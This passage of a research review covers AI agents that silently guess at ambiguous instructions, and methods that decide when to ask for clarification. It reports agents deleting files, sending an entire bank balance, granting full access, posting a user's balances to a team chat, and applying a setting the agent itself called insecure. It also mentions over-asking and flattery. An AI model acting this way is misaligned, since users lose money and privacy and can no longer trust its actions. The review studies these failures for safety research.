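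In one task, agents were asked to run a file-organising script that should be in the current folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted all the files. In another task, GPT-4.1 received an unclear instruction to transfer money. It guessed the account and the amount, and sent the entire checking balance of $2,350.

Agents also overlooked options that were already set, such as permission levels and subscriptions. One agent shared notes with "Full Access" permission. An agent that leaves a permission menu unchanged still decides what the other person can do with the file, as with the marketing box in the hotel example.

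A language model judged whether the agent in each run was heading for an undesired action and whether it completed that action. On the 30 ambiguous tasks, the nine models headed for an undesired action in 74.0% of runs on average and completed it in 42.6%. The rate of heading for one was lowest for Claude Opus 4, at 56.7%, and highest for DeepSeek-R1, at 90.0%. GPT-5 headed for one in 86.6% of runs and completed it in 50.0%.

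A low completion rate can make a weak agent look safe. Llama-3.2-11B moved toward an undesired action in 76.6% of runs but completed only 16.6%, mainly because it was bad at using a desktop. A more skilled agent with the same tendencies would complete more of these actions.

None of these percentages measures how often agents guess in ordinary use. Shayegani and colleagues tried candidate tasks on several agents and dropped those that did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 74% failure rate is partly a result of that selection. The comparisons between models are more informative, although with only 30 tasks, each one accounts for more than three percentage points of a model's score. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

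### What users report

User complaints, by contrast, come from tasks that nobody designed for a study, but they leave out the successes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases where an agent did a delegated task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded cases where it simply couldn't do the task, such as failing to fix a bug.

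One researcher first read posts from each community until 15 of them described such a failure, and the team drew up categories from the resulting 120. GPT-5.1 then searched larger and larger samples for failures that fitted no category, with a researcher reviewing each suggestion, until it found no new ones, which left 23 categories. GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection. To check its labels, two people labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. The categories the model assigned were right 95% of the time on average, but it found only about two thirds of the failures that the people found.

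The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In 276 of them (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. In 81 (1.2%), it asked when it should have gone ahead. Another 498 (7.5%) involved work outside the task the user had set.

Acting without asking overlaps only partly with silent assumption. Acting without asking includes cases where the action was clear but the agent didn't get the approval it needed, and it excludes minor guesses, such as choosing a file format without saying so.

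The percentages are also shares of reported failures, so they give no base rate. To calculate one, the researchers would need the total number of tasks the same users delegated in the same period. People also choose what to post, and nobody complains about a silent assumption that turned out right or that they haven't noticed.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents to test how well the Reddit posts reflect users' experience. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The ranking of categories by number of Reddit reports had almost no correlation with the ranking by experience (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). For instance, excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the reported failures, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. The survey's figures are rough because only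 14 to 17 people were asked about each category.

The ratio of 276 to 81 does not show that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much. Survey participants rated unnecessary questions only about 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, and people may not bother to post about them. Participants rated acting without asking as serious but hard to notice, so many cases of it may also go unreported.

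In October 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint carried an article by a Wall Street Journal reporter about Shane Mac, the head of a startup in Nashville. Mac used Grok Bot, an always-on agent from SpaceXAI. His "Personal CFO" agent could read his bank accounts, and a separate "Chief of Staff" agent was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. An employee alerted him to a team message containing his checking and savings balances, construction costs for a house, and regular payments for Netflix and car insurance.

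Mac later wrote that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". He said the Grok Bot team told him they had fixed the problem. The story rests on his account, and the article does not quote the instruction, so it isn't clear whether the agent noticed that more than one chat matched the instruction.

If Mac's account is right, the open parameter was the recipient. As a precaution, he had given the agent read-only access to the bank, so it could not move his money. But the harm came from posting the balances, which is a committing action in a different system. A schema check would also have allowed the message.

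The same article describes an agent from Meta that merged two children with the same first name into one guest on a birthday party list. The host caught the mistake by checking the list herself. Another user's agent booked a restaurant table even though it had been told she had other plans that evening. This second agent had the information but did not use it, so it had no need to ask.

### Failing to notice, or noticing and going on

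An agent may fail to ask because it didn't notice that information was missing, or because it noticed and answered anyway. Better detection of missing information helps mainly in the first case.

*Knowing but Not Showing* measured separately whether models recognize ambiguity and how they respond to it, using factual questions and no tools. The researchers gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous, under two conditions. In one, the models had to answer each question, and a separate model recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the other, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because several films include the role.

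Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when the researchers asked them to judge ambiguity, but when they had to answer, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models therefore usually answered even the questions they could identify as ambiguous.

The real gap is probably smaller than the difference between those two numbers. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones without understanding any of them. When the models had to answer, they were also told to answer directly, so they may sometimes have stayed silent about the ambiguity because they were following that instruction. The models are also old (the newest is from the GPT-4.1 generation),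 and a wrong answer to a trivia question does the user little harm.

For agents, the closest evidence comes from the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the problem shows up only during the work, such as files marked "do not delete" in a folder the agent is clearing. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, a tool had already returned the warning sign before the agent went ahead. Most of these failures therefore weren't caused by a failure to look, but a log of tool calls can't show whether the model understood what it had read.

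Agents' reasoning logs sometimes help explain why they act without asking. Shayegani and colleagues describe a run in which o4-mini wrote that the permission setting the user had requested was insecure, named a safer one, and then applied the insecure one. In other runs, the agent noted a danger but justified continuing because the user had made the request. Often the agent reasoned only about where to click, not whether to click. The researchers identified these patterns by reading the logs and did not count how common each one is.

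### Causes that researchers have tested

Some influences on asking have been varied directly while the tasks stayed the same.

Shayegani and colleagues found that cautionary instructions reduced undesired actions on ambiguous tasks. They reran their tasks with each of two additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The shorter addition told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. The longer one also told it to pause and reflect before every step. On the ambiguous tasks, the average share of runs heading for an undesired action fell from 74.0% to 64.4% with the shorter addition and to 58.9% with the longer one. The share that completed such an action fell from 42.6% to 36.3% and 29.2%, respectively.

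Individual models varied widely around these averages. With the longer prompt addition, Claude Opus 4's failure rate fell from 56.7% to 20.0%, so most of its failures came from a habit that a few sentences could change. GPT-5's rate fell only from 86.6% to 73.3%, and it completed slightly more undesired actions. All 90 tasks contained a problem, so the test doesn't show whether the cautious prompts also made agents balk at harmless requests. Pairing each task with a harmless version would have shown this.

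Background material can also make models less likely to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* gave models the same questions with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. With the passages, they answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often, though the drop was small because the rates were already close to zero. They also got no better at spotting ambiguous questions, and mostly became more likely to call a question clear. The researchers suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer. The test involved no agents, but if the result carries over to them, it is worrying, because an agent reads a great deal before it acts. A mailbox full of messages about a conference in Cambridge, for example, might make the model more confident that it knows which city is meant, even if the messages don't identify it.

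The surrounding software, or harness, matters for some models. *AgentAbstain* tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's harness and in OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, the model held back on 92.2% of the changed tasks instead of 79.0%, but its score on the complete tasks fell from 76.1% to 69.5%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed after the same kind of move. The Claude test also switched the service that ran the model, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a model holds back 79% of the time when it should in one product, a developer can't assume the same rate in another product built on it.

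Lack of skill does little to explain why agents guess. Within each model, *AgentAbstain* found almost no link between being able to do the complete version of a task and spotting the gap in the other version (the average correlation was −0.10). If agents guessed because the tasks were too hard for them, that correlation should have been positive. On 16 of the pairs, at least 16 of the 17 models could do the complete version, but at most one of them held back on the version with the gap.

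### Causes that researchers have only proposed

The most popular explanation is that training rewards finished tasks. Developers often train agents by letting them attempt many tasks and strengthening whatever behavior led to success. Suppose a task has a missing date and the agent's guess is right 60% of the time. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 on average. Asking scores 0 if nobody in the training environment can answer, so the agent learns to guess, even when a wrong guess would be disastrous outside training. Disclosing the guess adds nothing to the score, which depends only on whether the date was right.

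This argument is sound, but it depends on how companies set up their training, which they mostly don't disclose. None of the studies here tested whether changing a model's training changes the questions it asks.

Developers also train models on human ratings of their replies, and *Knowing but Not Showing* proposes that models have learned to keep quiet about ambiguity because raters prefer getting an answer over being asked a question. That would fit the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. However, the researchers did not look at any ratings, and they would have seen the same result if the models were simply following the prompt.

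Benchmarks may also contribute. *AgentAbstain* points out that a test which scores only completed tasks can't detect whether an agent knows when to stop. It also cites a paper by Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who argue that such tests build a bias towards compliance into agents. That would require developers to choose models or training methods by their scores on these tests. They very likely do, but none of these studies measured how much of the guessing comes from it.

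The model families changed in different directions, which casts doubt on any simple version of these explanations. The newer Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, but if the pressure to finish tasks were all that mattered, agents should have become steadily worse at it as developers trained them harder. Perhaps Anthropic and Google trained for this on purpose, which would support the view that rewards matter, but the test scores alone aren't enough to tell.

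A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks and reward only one copy for asking when a parameter is unspecified. AskBench, which *AgentAbstain* also cites, uses this kind of training to teach models when to ask. Success there would show that training can change the habit of assuming silently, but not that ordinary training caused it. The reward would need careful design, because a model rewarded for every question will ask too many. Some models already ask too many on LHAW, a benchmark of underspecified tasks.

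## Weighing a question against a guess

In decision theory, the value of a question is the loss an agent can expect if it acts now minus the loss it can expect if it hears the answer first. The agent should ask when that value is greater than the loss from asking itself.

### The rule

Write θ for what the user meant, and P(θ) for the probability that the agent gives to each possibility. L(a, θ) is the loss if the agent takes action a and the user meant θ. An agent that has to act now should choose the action with the lowest expected loss:

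loss now = minₐ Σ P(θ) L(a, θ)

An agent that asks first gets some answer r, updates its probabilities to P(θ | r), and then chooses. It can't know beforehand which answer it will get, so it averages over all of them (the first sum below runs over answers, the second over meanings):

loss after asking = Σ P(r) minₐ Σ P(θ | r) L(a, θ)

With c for the cost of asking, the agent should ask if

loss now − loss after asking > c

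The left side is never negative if the agent updates its probabilities correctly and the same actions remain available, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) show in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. This is because the agent could always ignore the answer and act as planned. But the left side can be zero. If a booking site doesn't let guests choose their floor, asking which floor the user prefers has no value, even if the agent has no idea, because no answer would change the booking.

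The formula becomes much shorter when there are only two readings, a right guess costs nothing, and a wrong guess costs L either way. If the likelier reading has probability p, the agent's best guess is wrong with probability 1 − p. A truthful answer removes the whole expected loss, so the agent should ask if

(1 − p) × L > c

The cost c includes more than the time it takes to type a reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long tasks, lists three parts: the interruption to whatever the person was doing, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust that an agent loses by asking too much. In conference week, if there is a one in ten chance that the room goes up by $100 while the agent waits, the delay alone adds $10 to c.

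### Two bookings, equally uncertain

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the user means Cambridge, England, and a 20% chance of Massachusetts. The room costs $300 and is non-refundable, and the user would pay about $5 to avoid an interruption. Booking now has an expected loss of 0.2 × $300 = $60, far more than $5, so the agent should ask.

Suppose the same room has free cancellation, and cancelling is about $2 worth of trouble. The expected loss is 0.2 × $2 = $0.40. The agent should book in England, tell the user that it assumed England, and explain how to cancel.

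The agent is equally uncertain in both cases. The table shows how the value of the question changes with the agent's confidence.

| Probability of the likelier city | Non-refundable (L = $300) | Refundable (L = $2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $150: ask | $1.00: use a default |
| 80% | $60: ask | $0.40: use a default |
| 95% | $15: ask | $0.10: use a default |
| 99% | $3: use a default | $0.02: use a default |

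The agent needs to be more than 98.3% sure of its guess before it can book the non-refundable room without asking, but it should book the refundable one without asking even if it is only 50% sure. An agent that asks whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, as in Matsnev's method, would treat the two bookings alike.

The $2 figure assumes that the user notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline. If there is a 10% chance that they don't, a wrong guess costs 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $300 = $31.80 on average. The expected loss from guessing rises to $6.36, so the agent should ask after all. Guessing and asking break even when that chance is about 8%. Disclosing the assumption therefore helps keep the default cheap, because a user who doesn't know about it can't correct it in time.

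"Loss now" in the full formula is the loss from the *best* action available now, which may be paying for a reversible option instead of making a plain guess. If the refundable rate is $3 more than the non-refundable one, the agent can book the refundable room for an expected loss of $3.40, which is less than the $5 cost of asking. If the refundable rate is $30 more, the expected loss is $30.40 and the agent should ask.

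The best guess is the one with the lowest expected loss, which isn't always the most likely reading. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user needs a hotel room for three nights and a 30% chance that they need it for four. An unused night wastes $100, while finding a room for a missing night at short notice costs $300. Booking three nights has an expected loss of $90 and booking four has one of $70, so an agent that can't ask should book four.

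### Horvitz's two thresholds

The general theory, the value of information, is older than software agents. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace it to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Ronald Howard in 1966. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) is the standard source for assistants that share an interface with their user. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.

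Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built his examples around LookOut, a program that worked with the Outlook email and calendar software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something in response. Its classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

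Horvitz chose among the three by expected utility, which is the same calculation with gains in place of losses. Each option has one utility if the user has the goal in question and another if not. The numbers here are invented:

| Option | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, acting has an expected utility of p, asking has 0.8 + 0.1p, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.7p. Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, but its utility is always at least 0.8. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility when p is below 0.25, asking when p is between 0.25 and about 0.89, and acting when p is higher. The program can store these two thresholds and compare each new probability with them instead of recalculating the utilities.

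The thresholds change with the consequences. If an unwanted appointment is easy to delete, the utility of acting wrongly might be 0.7 instead of 0, and the program should then act at any probability above 0.5. Horvitz also noted that an unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the probability has to be higher before the program opens one.

LookOut users could set the utilities themselves or, more simply, the two thresholds. Few people could say what an interruption is worth to them in dollars, but most could probably move a slider towards "ask me more often".

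Horvitz also wanted designers to make wrong guesses less harmful. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user pick the day. If the user ignored a question, the program waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That was reasonable for a calendar window, where the program could safely treat silence as a no. The user also reviewed and saved LookOut's draft appointments, so its worst mistakes were small compared with a mistaken non-refundable booking.

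### Working out the value with a language model

LookOut only had to determine whether the user wanted to schedule something, but an agent with dozens of tools may be unsure which tool to call and what to put in each field. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply the calculation to that problem with a system called SAGE-Agent.

SAGE-Agent tracks uncertainty about the parameters of the possible tool calls and chooses the question with the highest expected value of perfect information. This is the value of an answer that removes all doubt about the thing asked, so no real answer could be worth more. In the hotel case, "Which conference is it?" could score higher than "Which Cambridge?" because its answer settles more. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* presents this method as a remedy for agents that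 ask about low-impact details and miss critical ones.

The test set, ClarifyBench, uses a language model to play a user whose requests may be clear, ambiguous or impossible. According to the later conference version of *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, SAGE-Agent's coverage of ambiguous tasks was 7% to 39% higher than that of strong alternatives, and it asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. Improving both at once matters because an agent can easily improve one at the expense of the other.

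Suri and colleagues also used the uncertainty measure as a training signal. On When2Call, which tests whether a model chooses correctly between calling a tool and doing something else, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Rewards can apparently change this behavior substantially, at least in small models.

#### Rewarding information

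Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate small model, the clarifier, to decide when a question is needed. The clarifier reads each of the agent's tool calls and its result, then either writes one question for the user or does nothing.

During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, G. They measure how probable the clarifier finds the text of that goal, given the conversation x, and then measure it again after adding a question Q and its answer A. The reward is the change per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), where n is the number of tokens in G:

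R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / n

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of black sneakers for grey leather ones and put the exchange on a gift card. The average log probability of the goal's tokens starts at −3.26. If the clarifier asks whether the customer still wants the grey pair, the customer says yes and the average falls to −3.32, for a reward of about −0.05. If it asks how the customer wants to pay, the answer contains the gift card number and the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65, which means each token of the true goal has become almost twice as probable on average. Asking nothing earns zero, so the clarifier learns to ask nothing rather than ask a useless question.

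The first version of the training went wrong because the simulated user was too helpful. It revealed the next piece of the goal in response to any vague prompt, such as a request for additional information, so the clarifier learned to ask only vague questions. Deng and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a stricter one that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

The trained clarifier was tested on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. It had been trained only on shop tasks. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, and the total number of steps grew by only 0.3. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0%.

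A gain of 3.7 points is modest, and a single airline task is worth two points. But there was little room for improvement. One of the agents succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when the researchers gave it the user's full intent at the start, compared with 15.4% when the request was vague, so most of its failures had nothing to do with missing information. When the researchers varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a middling limit and then levelled off or fell.

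The bigger limitation is that the reward measures only information, not loss. The clarifier gets the same reward for learning a trivial fact as for learning an equally surprising one that prevents a disaster. It also asks only after a tool call, which may be too late. In one run, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600" without saying whether that meant the upgrade or the whole fare. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule about getting confirmation first.

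#### Rewarding a better outcome

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two objectives directly. Their system, REVOIR, needs no training. In the question-answering version, it works like this:

1. A language model writes five hypotheses about what the user meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and estimates how good that answer would be under each hypothesis.
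3. It writes five candidate questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the user's reply, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and estimates its quality.
4. It subtracts the cost of reading and writing the messages, and asks the best question if that comes out ahead of answering now.

A twin system, REIGN, does the same but values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. Both systems were tested on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user and a correctness score from 0 to 1. With a small Llama model, REVOIR reached 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions, while REIGN stayed below that even when it asked nine. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.49, and a model that had seen the right answer and reworded it scored 0.62. The saving in questions is more convincing than the slight difference in correctness. One competitor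 beat both by taking a vote among 20 attempts (0.56), but it used much more computation.

Then the researchers let the user correct a wrong answer, which made mistakes less harmful. REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it was the only method tested whose total of questions and corrections fell, to 3.6 per conversation at one setting. REIGN scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57) but needed 6.9 questions and corrections. REVOIR's result resembles the refundable hotel room example, although correcting a trivia answer is easier than cancelling almost any real transaction.

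ADAPT is a set of simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences on these tasks. A model trained specifically to ask on them satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

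Ordinary reasoning models did not do this calculation unprompted. With more time to think, GPT-5.4-mini tended to ask fewer questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. It seems to have used the extra time to compose its answer.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions whose answers are useful only together. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of guessing the city correctly and, independently, the same chance for the number of nights. A mistake about either or both wastes $300, and putting off the booking costs $100. Booking now has an expected loss of $225, so the agent would wait and lose $100. With one answer, booking would still have an expected loss of $150, so the agent would still wait, and neither question is worth anything on its own. Getting both answers would cost $10 and save the whole $100, but an agent that evaluates its questions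 one at a time asks neither.

### Removing information from tasks that work

Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wanted to see what questions are worth on longer jobs, so they took tasks that agents could already do at least in part and removed information from the instructions. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real code repairs.

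A language model split each instruction into removable pieces. It rated how badly the task would fail if the agent used the wrong value for a piece (criticality) and how easily the agent could recover the right one (guessability). It then ranked the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability), which is equivalent to the two-reading formula. In one payroll task, the original instruction was to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a salary file and put them in a spreadsheet. The altered version named the files and the columns but left out the calculation.

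A model's opinion that a piece is critical doesn't make it so. The researchers therefore ran agents on each altered task several times and classified the gap by what happened:

- *Outcome-critical:* every run failed.
- *Divergent:* some runs succeeded, and the runs ended in different states.
- *Benign:* every run ended in the same successful state, so the agents had reliably worked out what was missing.

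They also discarded alterations that produced a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from "Find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "Find all users", which an agent can correctly complete by listing everyone. The final set has 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

This is a practical way to test whether an open parameter is material without relying on anyone's intuition about the wording. The result depends on the agents tested, since a gap that was critical for these models may be benign for a better one.

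The set only includes tasks with details deleted, but the researchers also tried replacing details with vague phrases, such as "a specific shade of blue" for an exact colour code. On TheAgentCompany tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of the versions with deletions and 19.2% of those with vague phrases. *AgentAbstain* found a similar pattern with ambiguous verbs.

#### What asking recovered

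The agents then got a tool called ask_user, which passed questions to a simulated user who knew the original instruction. Success means that at least one of three runs completed the task. These are the results for the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks:

| Model | Original task | Information removed | With ask_user | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
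| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

(Pu and colleagues give 77% for Gemini 3 Pro in another breakdown of the same test.)

Asking recovered a little over half of the performance the models had lost. Nearly all of the gain came from the outcome-critical tasks, where the five-model average rose from 10% to about 63%. The average rose from 65% to 73% on divergent tasks and stayed at 94% on benign tasks, where the agents could fill the gaps themselves.

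Recovery was weaker elsewhere. On TheAgentCompany, average success fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its success rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

That last result is striking because the researchers had told the agents that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often these models, all from 2025, would ask without such a hint. They also overstate the value of asking, since the simulated user answered immediately and always had the original instruction.

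The gain per question is the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions asked. Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but it asked far more questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question.

A low average gain per question doesn't prove that an agent asks too much. An agent that asks only its single best question will have a high average, but it may leave other worthwhile questions unasked. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in 18% of runs there and gained less than five points. Under the rule, an agent should keep asking until the benefit of the next question is smaller than the burden of asking it, and the average doesn't show when that happens.

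#### Three users with different amounts of time

Pu and colleagues came closer to measuring the value of asking one more question by varying how disruptive it would be to the user. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks with three different notes about the user. The "supervisor" was in a live session, waiting to answer, and the agent was not to guess. The "standard" user was busy with other work but available. The "executive" was not to be disturbed unless the agent would otherwise get something factually wrong.

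When it asked no questions, the agent passed 39.3% of the task checkpoints. It asked 124 questions for the executive and passed 56.0%, 241 for the standard user and passed 63.1%, and 266 for the supervisor and passed 64.9%. The first 124 questions raised the pass rate by about 0.13 percentage points each, and the next 117 by about 0.06 each.

The agent also asked more often when the missing information mattered. It asked 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks for the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks for the executive. A sentence about how busy the user is can therefore partly replace c, without any calculation. The agent asked the executive 142 fewer questions than the supervisor and scored about nine points lower, a trade that would be worthwhile for some tasks and disastrous for others. The test doesn't show whether the agent struck the right balance, because it counts every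 failed checkpoint the same, whether it is a misnamed file or a payment to the wrong person.

#### Faults in the questions

A language model also read the runs in which agents asked questions and labelled the faults in those questions. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. Wording faults appeared in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In 35% to 47% of runs, depending on the model, the agent asked about the wrong thing or missed a critical gap. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs, and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. Bad timing was rare, at 4% or less.

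Among the runs that failed even though the agent had asked questions, it asked too few in 48%, compared with 26% overall, and aimed them badly in 58%, compared with 41% overall. This fits the idea that poor questions limit recovery, but difficult tasks could also cause both poor questions and failures.

Telling the agent to plan didn't solve the problem. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 80% of runs when it had to write an explicit plan and in 73% when it didn't, but its overall success was slightly lower with the plan.

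### When the numbers are wrong

In every practical version of the rule, p and L are the agent's own estimates. A small error in p can reverse the decision. An agent that is 99% sure of the city puts the expected loss on the $300 booking at $3 and doesn't ask. If agents that claim to be 99% sure are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is actually $60. Conformal prediction can correct for this overconfidence, but only in situations that resemble the calibration examples.

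Worse, the agent may never consider the right possibility. All ten invented hotel drafts used the non-refundable rate, so an agent that based its estimate on them would conclude that the rate was certain and that asking about it was worthless. REVOIR has the same weakness because it can weigh only the hypotheses it has written down. It also uses its confidence in its leading hypothesis to estimate the chance that the user will correct an answer, so an overconfident agent will underestimate both its risk of error and the need for correction.

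L can be wrong too. An agent that overlooks the words "non-refundable" will set L at $2 instead of $300. This suggests that the agent should check the terms before calculating, and should assume an action is irreversible when it can't tell.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definitions also leave out harm to other people, because the reward is the user's and the costs are the user's time and trouble. Suppose an agent is about to send a colleague's medical note to a mailing list that may or may not be the right one. The user might have to do little more than apologise for a mistake, in which case the formula would favour guessing. A designer can add the colleague's loss to L, but somebody has to assign it a value, and the user who sets the preferences isn't the person who would be harmed.

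The risk from small guesses also adds up. Suppose a task has 30 open parameters, the agent is 99% sure of each, and one or more mistakes would waste $300 in total. Each guess has an expected loss of about $3, so none justifies a $5 question. But the chance that all 30 are right is only 74%, and the expected loss for the whole task is about $78. Thirty separate questions would cost $150, so the agent is right not to ask them. It should still show the user one list of all 30 values before paying, if checking the list costs less than $78. The agent therefore has to apply the rule to the whole set of guesses as well as to each one.

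Finally, a rare catastrophe can have the same expected loss as a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying records worth a million dollars has an expected loss of $1, so under the formula a question that costs $5 isn't worth asking. Most owners of the records would still want to be asked, and a language model's estimates can't reliably distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand. For actions like these, designers can use fixed rules that override the calculation.

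## Rules that settle in advance what must go back

An agent that underestimates how bad a mistake would be also underestimates the value of asking the user first. A designer can guard against this with a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's estimate, such as "never pay for a non-refundable room without the user's approval".

The test results are another reason not to rely on the model's judgement. The agents in *AgentAbstain* were no more cautious when taking committing actions than when producing reports, and a rule tied to the type of action can add that caution. There are also questions that no model can answer from the request alone. Even if the model knows a lot about hotels, the company has to decide whether an employee may spend £250 of its money on a room.

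### The rebooking specification

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose turning a loosely worded request into a written specification before the agent acts on it. They call this intent compilation, after the compilers that translate code into a form a computer can run. The specification has four parts, which they call contracts. Their main example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

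| Contract | What it settles | In the rebooking example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What the user is asking for | The traveller, the trip, the meeting time, and arrival before the meeting starts |
| Evidentiary | Which information the agent may rely on | The current travel policy, the current booking, and airline data less than 15 minutes old |
| Procedural | How the agent may do the job | Retrieve the booking, check the policy, search for alternatives, hold a fare, and release it if necessary |
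| Institutional | What the agent has authority to do | Act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, with a fare increase of at most $200 |

Armesto and Kolb write some of these rules as structured text that a program could read. The entry for a missing meeting time is "ask", so the agent doesn't have to estimate how much harm a wrong guess would do. Under another rule, policy overrides preference, which would also settle the hotel dispute between an employer's £150 cap and an employee's £250. If the trip is international, carries a visa risk or costs over $200 more, the agent has to escalate, which means passing the decision to a person with the authority to make it.

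Together, the four contracts define the delegation envelope:

D = { a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here, *a* is a possible action, and the four Greek letters are yes-or-no tests, one for each contract. The symbol ∧ means "and", so an action is in the envelope only if it passes all four. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. In the example, the agent may hold a fare and draft a notification. It must ask about a fare increase close to the cap, and it may not buy a ticket or change an international itinerary without approval.

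Even this short example has two problems. Armesto and Kolb want the agent to ask when the increase is close to the $200 limit, but the structured version tests only whether the increase exceeds it, so the agent wouldn't ask about an increase of $195. The limit also seems to apply to holding a fare rather than buying a ticket, since buying needs approval. A programmer who saw only the line about acting alone might let the agent buy a ticket without asking.

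### A threshold that rises with severity

Yes-or-no tests work when a program can look up the answer, as with a fare or a cabin class. Often a model has to judge whether a test is met, for instance whether "the meeting" is the one on Tuesday. For such cases, Armesto and Kolb define a second envelope, which admits an action only if

Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) ] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is a score for how severe the action's consequences could be, and α is the confidence required at that score. The required confidence can rise with severity but never fall.

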